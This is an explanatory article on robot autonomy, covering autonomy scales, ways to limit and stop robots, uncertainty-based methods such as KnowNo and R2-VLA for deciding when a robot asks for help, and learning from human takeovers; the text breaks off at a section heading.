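# Limiting Robot Autonomy: How People and Robots Are Trained to Work Together, and How Much Autonomy Is Safe

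## What does it mean for a robot to be autonomous?

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot chooses and carries out actions without human input. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard that defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" for moving around, handling objects or positioning them. Researchers have tried to put degrees of autonomy on a scale since the 1970s, but they still disagree about what the scale should measure, which complicates setting a limit.

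*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a study of robot training, describes a two-armed robot that clears a table by moving two bowls into a dish-drying basket. The right arm picks up a green bowl and hands it to the left arm, which sets it in the basket. The arms then repeat the sequence with a blue bowl, which must go on top of the green one. The right gripper sometimes misses the blue bowl's rim. The left gripper sometimes takes too shallow a hold at the handover, and the bowl falls when the right gripper lets go.

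People could run this robot in several ways. In teleoperation, a person at a distance watches through cameras, moves both arms with hand controls and makes every decision. The robot could instead run its own policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does next, while a supervisor is responsible for watching it, answering its requests and stepping in. If the supervisor sees the left gripper close on too little of the rim, they can switch the arms to manual control before the right gripper opens. A switch from robot to person is called a takeover, and the robot can also start one by pausing to ask for help. Finally, the robot could clear the table alone, with no supervisor.

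The policy in this case is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers typically pretrain such models on large collections of images and text, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, which gives the models some general knowledge of things like bowls and baskets. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes them as reactive, meaning that they go straight from the current view to a movement, with no model of how the scene will develop. Because of this weakness, the supervisor has to foresee that a badly held bowl is about to drop.

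### Ability, permission and attention

A robot can go from working under supervision to working alone with no change to the machine or its policy. Its ability stays the same, but its owner has given it wider permission and it takes up less of people's attention. In everyday talk, people call a robot "more autonomous" without distinguishing between its ability, its permission and the attention it takes up.

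*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine operates without outside help. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars rover had little self-directedness, however well it could drive, because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

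Ability can be given an exact form. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, start from every course of events that a robot's program can produce, from any starting state, within a time limit. They call this set the behaviour potential, BP. The courses of events that pass through a goal state form the success potential, SP, and the ratio of the two sizes is the robot's fulfilment:

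Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Suppose the bowls start in 50 different positions and the policy gets both into the basket from 40 of them. Fulfilment is then 0.8, and the ten failures measure how much help the robot needs. Goodrich and colleagues tested this measure on a simulated robot crossing a grid with narrow passages. When the robot moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time and was allowed 40 steps, it reached the goal in none of 50 runs. With 90% reliable movement, 60 steps and a policy that gave more weight to distant rewards, it reached the goal in all 50. Fulfilment depends on the setting as well as the robot, so a slippery table would lower it even if the robot stayed the same. A perfect score also doesn't imply much skill, since a thermostat with one simple goal can have a fulfilment of 1 and hardly any behaviour.

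Their definition also shows why robots are hard to rank by ability. One robot has a higher level than another only if it succeeds everywhere the other does and somewhere else too. When they ran three policies through the same 50 trials, the weakest succeeded only twice, but one success was in a trial that both stronger policies failed, so by this definition neither outranks it.

People decide what a robot is permitted to do. A robot that stacks bowls perfectly may still not be allowed to do it in a room with a toddler. People also often confuse permission with ability in software. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of the autonomy of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure what people have authorised an agent to do.

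How much attention a user must give a robot also varies separately. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), people directed kitchen robots with an eye tracker and EEG, which picks up brain signals through electrodes on the scalp. The same system had three autonomy settings, and users had less to do at each higher one. At the lowest setting, they steered the robot by eye, picked out objects and gave a command for each action. At the middle setting, they looked at a landmark and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest, they chose only a food or drink, and the robot did the rest.

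When a person helps a robot, the robot can achieve more but the person can achieve less, because helping takes attention from other work. Goodrich and colleagues build this tradeoff into their account. In one of their examples, the robot does best when it asks before acting, but the robot and person together achieve most when the robot acts first and reports afterwards, since that interrupts the person less. The example rests on assumed values, and if a mistake were more serious than a dropped bowl, asking first could easily be better for the pair.

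### The main scales

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled vehicles and arms for underwater jobs too deep or dangerous for divers. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the possibilities between human control and full autonomy. Later authors condensed their three-page table into ten lines, roughly as follows:

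| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports |
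| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The table's original heading limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing where to grip the blue bowl. Most later users dropped that restriction and applied the levels to whole machines. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as saying that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

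*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scale by scoring four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer tries out a level for each function and checks how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong action. The bowl robot might find the bowls and work out their position by itself (high on the first two functions), propose a grip and wait for approval (level 5 on decision), then move its arms unaided (high on action). The scheme is still in use; *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023), for instance, applies the ten points to the decisions and actions of farm robots. It is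 less suited to a VLA, in which one network goes from image to movement, so the designer has to create a gap between analysis and decision where a person can approve anything.

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the approach to robots in 2014, in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They divided a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting, and their levels run from full manual operation through teleoperation and several kinds of shared control to full autonomy. To choose a level, the designer first decides which parts of the task the robot should perform, given how much harm an error would do and how unpredictable the surroundings are, and then assesses to what extent the robot can perform them. The most useful feature of the procedure is that it keeps these two steps separate. The designer then chooses a level, works out how a person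 will influence the robot, and considers the effects on that person's trust and awareness.

Drivers are more likely to know the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from 0 to 5. At level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road throughout. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 3 it does so only within its operating domain, the stated places and conditions in which it may act on its own, and a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 car is also limited to a domain but can bring itself to a safe state without a person taking over. A level 5 car can drive anywhere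 a human driver could.

Sheridan still had doubts about the middle of this scale. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018), which he wrote with Toshiyuki Inagaki, examines level 3, where the car may disengage some time after it prompts the driver to take over. The definition assumes that the driver responds, which no standard can guarantee.

When the bowl robot runs its policy from start to finish while a supervisor watches every movement, ready to take over, it is near the top of one of these scales and below the middle of another. For the choice of grip, it is at about level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it chooses, acts and reports to a person only if asked. By analogy with the SAE levels, which concern road vehicles, it is at level 2, because a person has to watch constantly and catch the errors.

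The two scales disagree because Sheridan and Verplank graded who makes a decision and who hears about it, while the SAE graded who performs the task and who must be ready when it goes wrong. If the robot displays each grip and waits three seconds for a veto, it falls to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but stays at level 2 on the SAE's. If the supervisor may read a book until the robot calls, the robot rises to level 3 on the SAE's scale, but its choice of grip does not change level on Sheridan and Verplank's.

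*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a newer scale for robots, with levels L0 to L5 that each pair an ability with a human role. A robot that follows written instructions through a task of several steps belongs at L3, where people step in only on request. The bowl robot arguably has L3 ability, but its supervisor watches continuously, which is the human role at L2. Because the scale ties ability to human role, it has no level for a capable robot that people have good reason to watch.

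### What one number hides

Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels take some ability for granted and specify a relationship, namely who may start, end or interrupt the robot's behaviour. The levels specify even this incompletely. Johnson and colleagues examined a version of level 6 in which the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", and found that the list of functions included no stop. At level 7 the robot reports after acting, and the definition leaves open whether the supervisor could have interrupted it.

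Machines at low levels of autonomy can also have a lot of influence over a decision. A machine at level 3 only narrows the options, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, whoever programmed the filter has already made most of the decision. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone out to buy groceries. A level of autonomy therefore means little unless the task and situation are specified.

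Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed how 500 papers use the term "autonomy". In 238 of them it was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those autonomy meant how little a human operator is involved in the robot's operation. Many such scales assume that human and robot involvement add up to a fixed total, so that 90% human involvement means 10% robot involvement. Kim and colleagues measure the two separately. A teleoperated arm and a swarm of drones may both keep an operator busy, but the arm would sit idle without its operator, while the drones pursue a goal. Their taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, including how much of the robot's behaviour is left undetermined before it starts and how much reasoning it does. One study found that more autonomy raised people's trust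 in a robot and another found that it lowered trust, which Kim and colleagues suggest is because the studies measured different forms of autonomy. The ability to disregard a human command matters a good deal for safety, but only one of the papers they reviewed included it.

The scales have defenders. Parasuraman and colleagues offered theirs as an objective basis for deciding what to automate, and a designer who must set a level for each of four functions will at least notice that a robot can gather information freely without also acting freely. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others answers some of the doubts the engineer David Kaber had raised about its use in design. Regulators and manufacturers have a more practical reason to keep a scale, because they need common terms. In SAE International's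 *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee responsible compares the standard to a constitution that more specialised groups can build on. The same revision added terms for remote assistance and remote driving, so the vocabulary can grow as practice changes.

This defence is weakest where the scales are used for prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, largely agreed with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in real operating environments. The scales are therefore decent shorthand for an arrangement that someone has already described in full, but a poor basis for predicting whether it will be safe. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of hospital robots, recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the software may recommend, how far work proceeds without input,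 and who approves, overrides and is accountable for the work. This extra detail is surely worthwhile for a robot that hands things to patients.

### Ways to limit a robot's autonomy

The simplest limit is on the tasks and places in which a robot may act. The bowl robot might have permission to handle plastic bowls in an empty kitchen and nothing else. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, grades permission from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (open autonomy) and caps it according to how closely the task involves a human body. A robot that physically assists someone is limited to A2, with live supervision, and one that takes part in clinical procedures is limited to A1. No robot can qualify for A5, because the proposal holds that present evidence cannot support operation without any supervision or bounds. If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its permission, the permission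 lapses and drops a level automatically, so demotion does not depend on someone being willing to order it.

Another way to limit a robot's autonomy is to require a person's consent. The robot may have to wait for approval before every grip, allow time for a veto, or ask for help only when it is unsure. Asking only when unsure takes far less of the person's attention, but it works only if the robot can tell when it is unsure. The person and robot can also share control, both shaping the same movement at once, as when a person guides an arm towards a bowl and the robot corrects the final approach.

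People can keep the ability to stop a robot, whatever else it does, and engineers have built this in from early on. SUPERMAN, a computer-assisted robot arm that T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT in the late 1970s, gave its operator two ways to interrupt a running program. Pulling on the control stick returned the arm to manual control at once, and a stop button froze all action until the operator signalled to continue. The stick and the arm could be in different positions when the operator took over, so the system had to align them first. Stopping the bowl robot takes similar care. Freezing both arms in the middle of a handover leaves the bowl where it is, but cutting the power drops it if the grippers need power to keep their hold.

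## How can a robot learn when to ask for help?

A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure needs a measure of its uncertainty and a cut-off above which it asks. Many robots plan with a large language model, the text-predicting network behind chatbots, and these models often give high probability to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that sets the cut-off by comparing the model's confidence with the right answers in a set of past cases. Earlier training methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, already had robots hand over control in unfamiliar or risky states. KnowNo adds a statistical guarantee of reaching a success rate that the user chooses.

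### Choosing between plans

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would distort comparisons between short and long plans.

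KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person and asks them to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. People first collect N example situations and mark the correct option in each. Every example then gets a score:

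score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. The method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the score q in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the target error rate. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the owner of the bowl-stacking robot collects 19 examples and accepts errors in 10% of cases. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. Someone now tells it to put the bowl in the basket. The model gives 0.55 to the green bowl, 0.30 to the blue bowl and 0.15 to everything else combined. Both bowls stay on the list, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model had given 0.80 to the green bowl and 0.15 to the blue one, the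 robot would have picked up the green bowl without asking.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest is therefore at least 18 in 20, and when that happens, the correct option is on the robot's list. This holds however unreliable the model's confidence is. A worse model produces higher scores, which reduce the confidence an option needs to stay on the list, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched from Google's PaLM-2L to GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options D and E, the robot still chose correctly at the target rate, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

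An owner could still collect an unlucky set of examples. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and made the cut-off strict enough to give a 99% chance that the target would hold for the set they had drawn. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Longer tasks also need a different score, because each step changes the situation at the next and so the steps are not independent examples. The method treats a whole sequence as one example and scores it by the step where the model had least confidence in the correct option, which allows a single cut-off to cover every step.

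Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options to the list, starting with the one the model is most confident in, until their confidences add up to a chosen total. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person. The model had information about only some of those tastes. The researchers adjusted both methods to produce correct plans about 76% of the time. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps when using KnowNo and at 72% when using the simpler rule. Without help, 41% of plans were correct. Ren and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, KnowNo reduced the amount of help by 10 to 24% compared with the alternatives. Even so, the robot in the food test asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby.

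A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers the choice of plan but assumes that the robot can carry it out. In a test in an office kitchen with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

### Asking too often

A robot with a reliable helper could meet almost any target by asking at every step, so a method also has to limit the number of questions. Some questions arise because the language model offers options that make no sense. If a user asks for a "coffee cup" and the robot's cameras have found no object of that name, the model may still list "pick up coffee cup" as a possible step, and the robot then asks the person to choose between that step and one involving a real object.

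*LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies the model's confidence in each option by a feasibility score. One version of the score is 0 if the option mentions an object that the cameras have not found, and 1 otherwise. Another is a language model's estimate of the probability that the action is possible and safe, which rules out the metal bowl in the microwave example without a person's help. In real-world tests at a success rate of 70%, the method made over a third fewer requests for help than KnowNo, which uses the model's confidence alone. The object check also introduces a new failure, because if the cameras miss the right object, the correct option scores 0 and never reaches the person.

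How many questions are too many depends on the cost of a mistake. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist a person through a series of steps, combines the two in one number:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that gives the right help at 90% of steps and asks a question every second step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. One that is right at 75% of steps and asks every tenth step scores higher, at 0.75 / 1.1 = 0.68. That ranking seems reasonable for laying a table but not for handing out medicines, and the formula has no term to distinguish the two tasks.

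### From plans to movements

KnowNo needs a short list of plans, but a VLA outputs a stream of small movements. Its errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts slightly off the rim of a bowl and takes too shallow a hold. A list of plans wouldn't include an error like this.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system that decides when to ask for help while the robot is moving. It builds on VLAs that look up recorded demonstrations as they work. At each decision, the software finds the four demonstration images most similar to the current view and gives the VLA those moments as examples. This helps the robot with new tasks without retraining, but the robot can still make the wrong movement when the examples are good. In one simulated run, the robot had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet.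 It found demonstrations of exactly that task but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet at step 85.

R2-VLA adds a small network called an uncertainty predictor. It reads the VLA's internal state just before the VLA outputs a movement, and estimates how far that movement will be from what an expert would do. To train it, Liu and colleagues ran the VLA on recorded demonstrations and measured the actual gap, u, between the two:

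u = √( average of [ (robot's action − expert's action) / σ ]² )

The average covers every dimension of the movement and every action in the short sequence that the VLA plans at once. Dividing by σ, the usual spread of values in each dimension, puts quantities like gripper opening and arm rotation on a common scale. The researchers kept the VLA fixed during this training because the gap would otherwise have changed while the predictor was learning to predict it.

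They also deliberately gave the VLA misleading demonstrations. Some came from the wrong task, some from the right task at the wrong moment, and some from the same scene with a different goal. The predictor still had to estimate the gap itself, so a misleading demonstration that did no harm counted as low uncertainty. This made the robot more selective about asking for help. With MiniVLA, the smallest of the three VLAs they tested, it asked at 21% of decisions instead of 34%, and succeeded slightly more often.

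When the robot is working, it compares the estimated gap, û, with a threshold, λ:

ACT if û ≤ λ
ASK if û > λ

If the robot asks, an expert supplies the movement for that decision. Choosing λ is difficult because it is a threshold on movement error, while the owner cares about whether the bowls reach the basket. An error that is harmless while the arm crosses open space could make it drop a bowl at the handover. Liu and colleagues therefore judge each threshold by the outcomes of complete tasks. They look for the λ that minimises H(λ), the share of decisions at which the robot asks for help, while keeping R(λ), the probability that the task fails, at or below a limit ε. The user has to choose ε without guidance from the method.

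Each handover changes where the robot goes next, so a lower threshold doesn't always lead to more questions overall, and the only way to compare thresholds is to try them.

### Testing a threshold

For each candidate threshold, the robot runs N trial tasks, with the expert available, and the researchers count the failures, F. A low count could be luck. They therefore calculate how likely a count that low would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit:

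p = Pr(B ≤ F), where B follows a binomial distribution with N trials and failure probability ε

If the limit on the failure rate is 10%, a robot exactly at the limit would fail ten times on average in 100 trials. The probability that it would fail three times or fewer is about 0.008, and the probability that it would fail four times or fewer is about 0.024. If the test requires this probability, p, to be 0.01 or less, a threshold with three failures passes and one with four does not, even though a 4% failure rate is well below the limit.

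The test is this strict because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. To keep the total chance of approving any bad threshold at 5%, the method divides 5% by the number of candidates. With five candidates, the result is the 0.01 in the example. Liu and colleagues used ten, which gives 0.005, so three failures in 100 would no longer pass. Of the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with which the robot asked for help least often.

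The test is very hard to pass with few trials. With 50 trials and a 10% limit, even a perfect record gives p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0052, which is just above the 0.005 cutoff. More trials let the method approve less cautious thresholds. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of trials from 50 to 400 for one VLA, the robot asked for help at 46% of decisions instead of 55%, and its success rate stayed at about 72%.

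These trials take little effort in simulation but would take a lot on a physical robot. The standard setting is 200 trials for each of ten thresholds, or 2,000 runs with an expert on call, which would take more than 33 hours at one minute per run. The result also applies only to the robot as it was during the trials. R2-VLA can store the expert's corrections as new demonstrations, which changes how it behaves, so it needs a new threshold and new trials after each update. In the simulated tests, it succeeded more often and asked for help less often as the corrections accumulated.

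Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same VLAs working without help. It reached the chosen success rate in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. The tests used no physical robot, and the "expert" was another trained policy, so these gains are little evidence of what would happen with a human helper.

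Any robot should do better if an expert makes some of its moves, so R2-VLA is best compared with a robot that asks for help equally often but at random. With the VLA called π0-FAST, the success rate was 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments and 72.0% with help at the moments R2-VLA selected. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right moments. The pattern was the same for the other two VLAs, where the success rate was about eight points higher with R2-VLA than with random asking.

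The targets were modest, though. Liu and colleagues mostly set them at least five percentage points above each VLA's success rate without help, which meant 35 or 40% on the long tasks. On those tasks, π0-FAST asked for help at 66% of decisions and still succeeded only 42.7% of the time. This met the 40% target, but a person who had to supply two-thirds of the movements would gain little over teleoperating the robot.

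### Reading uncertainty from the output

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler signal, the entropy of the VLA's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible movements. With this signal and the same method of choosing a threshold, π0-FAST asked for help at 59% of decisions instead of 49% and succeeded slightly less often. But a single entropy value leaves out a lot of information. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses several such signals and tracks how they change as the VLA produces a movement.

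INSIGHT works with VLAs that output a movement as a string of tokens, which are codes that software converts into motion. For each token, it records four numbers: the entropy, how improbable the chosen token was, and separate estimates of the uncertainty caused by ambiguous data and by gaps in what the model has learned. A small network takes the whole sequence and outputs a score for whether the robot needs help.

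Karli and colleagues trained this network in two ways. In one version, an expert went through the recordings and marked every step at which the robot needed help. In the other, the network learned only from whether each run had succeeded, which is much cheaper to record. They tested both on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, along with a conformal threshold on the average entropy of each step:

| Method | Share of needed requests it made | Share of its requests that were needed |
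|---|---|---|
| Network trained on marked steps | 78% | 80% |
| Network trained on outcomes | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% |

The conformal threshold caught slightly more of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. The network trained on outcomes rarely asked for help and missed most of the steps that needed it. The network trained on marked steps did best, though it could still ask too often. It averaged about seven requests per failed run, where one early request might have been enough, and 0.7 per successful run.

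Unlike R2-VLA, INSIGHT has no setting for an acceptable rate of task failure. Karli and colleagues scored its requests for help against labels, without having a person respond to them. Their results therefore show that the requests came at sensible moments, but not how many task failures the help would have prevented.

### An unclear instruction or a missing skill

A robot might be unsure because it doesn't know what someone wants or because it lacks the skill to do it. Asking a question solves the first problem in a few seconds but doesn't help with the second. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes between these cases.

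The robot's policy first proposes ten sequences of movements. A network called a world model predicts what the cameras would see if the robot carried out each one. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and the system adds "none of the above" as an option. It then narrows the options using conformal prediction, much as KnowNo does. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person what they want. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over with a hand controller, and later trains on the correction.

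Overconfidence is a particular problem. If a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten proposed movements lead to the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole with great confidence and ignore that the user may be left-handed. Conformal prediction can compensate, but only by keeping long lists of options, which makes the robot ask too often. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible meanings of the instruction, estimate how likely each one is, and judge the movements separately under each meaning. If the user might be left-handed and no movement leads to the left-hand hole, some of the probability goes to "none of the above". Asking the model to reason step by step was less useful, because it found ambiguity almost everywhere and the rate of questions came close to 100%.

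On a real robot arm that placed a cup in one of two bins, the earlier method without calibration succeeded with 10 of 20 ambiguous instructions. The new system succeeded with 13 when it could ask questions, and with 16 after it had also trained on people's corrections. When clear instructions were included, it reached its 85% target, but it fell slightly short on a harder insertion task and in a simulation. With 20 trials per condition, a difference of three successes is weak evidence on its own.

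The system also needed less physical help. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. Disagreement is a poor signal in this task because there are many good ways to pick up a cup. The comparison somewhat favours the new system because Yuan and colleagues count each question as one step of intervention, however long the person takes to answer.

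An unsure robot also has alternatives to asking. In *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), the VLA proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one with the smallest predicted gap from an expert's. The robot can also pause if its internal state looks unlike those in normal runs. In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), an unsure robot commits to a shorter stretch of movement, or to none. These methods take up less of people's attention, but the robot can't use them to find out which bowl someone wanted.

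### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees in KnowNo and R2-VLA depend on the robot working in conditions like those during calibration. If the owner of the bowl robot calibrates it with plastic bowls and then buys glass ones, the argument about ranks no longer applies, because the new cases don't come from the same source as the old. Karli and colleagues measured the effect by moving objects around and adding unfamiliar ones. INSIGHT's better network caught 78% of the steps that needed help before the changes and 43% after. Their conformal threshold, which they had set to miss at most 20% of such steps, missed 18% before the changes and 25% after.

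Performance doesn't always fall this far. Karli and colleagues also trained a network on all their real-world runs and tested it on simulated runs with different tasks and a differently trained VLA. The network correctly predicted success or failure in 82% of the simulated runs, compared with 94% for a network trained on simulated runs.

If conditions change only slightly, the guarantee weakens only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns a different use of the method, proves that the guarantee drops by no more than the total variation distance between the old conditions and the new. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two sets of conditions. If it is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes, at worst, an 85% guarantee. But the owner of a household robot has no practical way to measure this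 distance for a kitchen the robot has never worked in.

The researchers mostly respond by narrowing their claims or collecting new data. Lyu and colleagues claim a guarantee only for conditions like those in calibration, and treat their tests under other conditions as ordinary experiments. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather its examples in the user's own home. Liu and colleagues require fresh trials from the current setting after each update, which works if someone notices that the setting has changed. Lyu and colleagues' monitor for abnormal states might detect some changes, but without a guarantee.

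Even in familiar conditions, the promised success rate is an average. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time could still fail most of its handovers if handovers are a small part of its work.

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the helper always picks the correct option when it is on the list. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that future versions could include a model of human error. Their kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of cases, so a helper who chose wrongly one time in ten could add almost seven percentage points of failures. R2-VLA accounts better for a helper's mistakes, because its trials count every failed task, including those that fail because of the expert's own moves. However, the helper used in practice must then be as good as the one in the trials. This is easier to ensure with a trained policy, which performs much the same every day, than with a person, who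 may stop paying attention after answering hundreds of requests.

A robot's questions can make a wrong answer more likely. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) examined the questions two AI models produced after a robot had failed. Neither model ever produced an open question about what had gone wrong, even when it had just concluded that it couldn't determine the cause. Most of the questions asked the person to confirm the cause the model already favoured. A supervisor asked "Did the bowl slip?" may say yes and never mention that something was blocking the camera.

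*Is That Clear?* (2026) found that a chatbot's clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still contains problems. If people react to robots in the same way, someone helping a robot may pick the best option it lists when they should reject them all.

Finally, someone has to recognise failures. A simulator can record automatically whether each task succeeded, but on a physical robot a person or another system has to judge. Missing even a few failures can change the test's result. In the example with 100 trials and a 10% limit, a threshold passed with three recorded failures. If the judge had missed another three, the true count would be six and p would be about 0.12, far too high to pass.

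Failures within a task are even harder to label. For INSIGHT, the expert marked a step as needing help if the movement did not contribute to the task, which Karli and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. Yuan and colleagues assume that their world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions of those outcomes are accurate. They attribute the shortfall on two of their three tasks to the world model's difficulty with precise contact between objects, and propose also measuring the model's uncertainty.

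None of these methods distinguishes between minor and serious failures when it sets its cut-off. Putting a bowl in the wrong bin counts the same as dropping it on someone's foot. If the test checks only whether the robot completed the task, a run in which the arm chips a bowl and then puts it in the right place can count as a success. A robot that works near people would therefore need a separate limit on harm as well as a 10% limit on failed tasks.

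## How does a robot learn from people taking over?

When a person takes over to get a robot through a difficult moment, the robot's software can record their movements as training data. Robots that learn this way usually start by copying recorded demonstrations, a method called behavioural cloning. Copying works until the robot gets into a situation that none of the recordings contain, and takeovers supply examples of what to do there.

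### Why copying breaks down

Suppose a person teleoperates the bowl robot through 50 perfect runs, and in every recording the left gripper grips the rim deeply. When the robot runs its own policy, it grips the rim slightly too shallowly. No recording shows how to correct a shallow grip, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong movement would take it even further from the situations in the recordings.

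Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that if a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations the demonstrator met, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. The limit grows with T² because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. With one mistake per 1,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

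More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person's laps around a track floating in space. The kart kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the program learned from a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. It often got stuck against an obstacle, where the planning program had never been.

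Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the situations that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

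DAgger also has a better guarantee. The extra penalty grows roughly with u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert acts from then on. When the bowl robot handles a plastic bowl, u is small because an expert can pick up a dropped bowl in a few steps, but u is large for a glass bowl because dropping it ends the task. In the worst case u is as large as T, so the guarantee is no better than for copying.

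### When the person decides to take over

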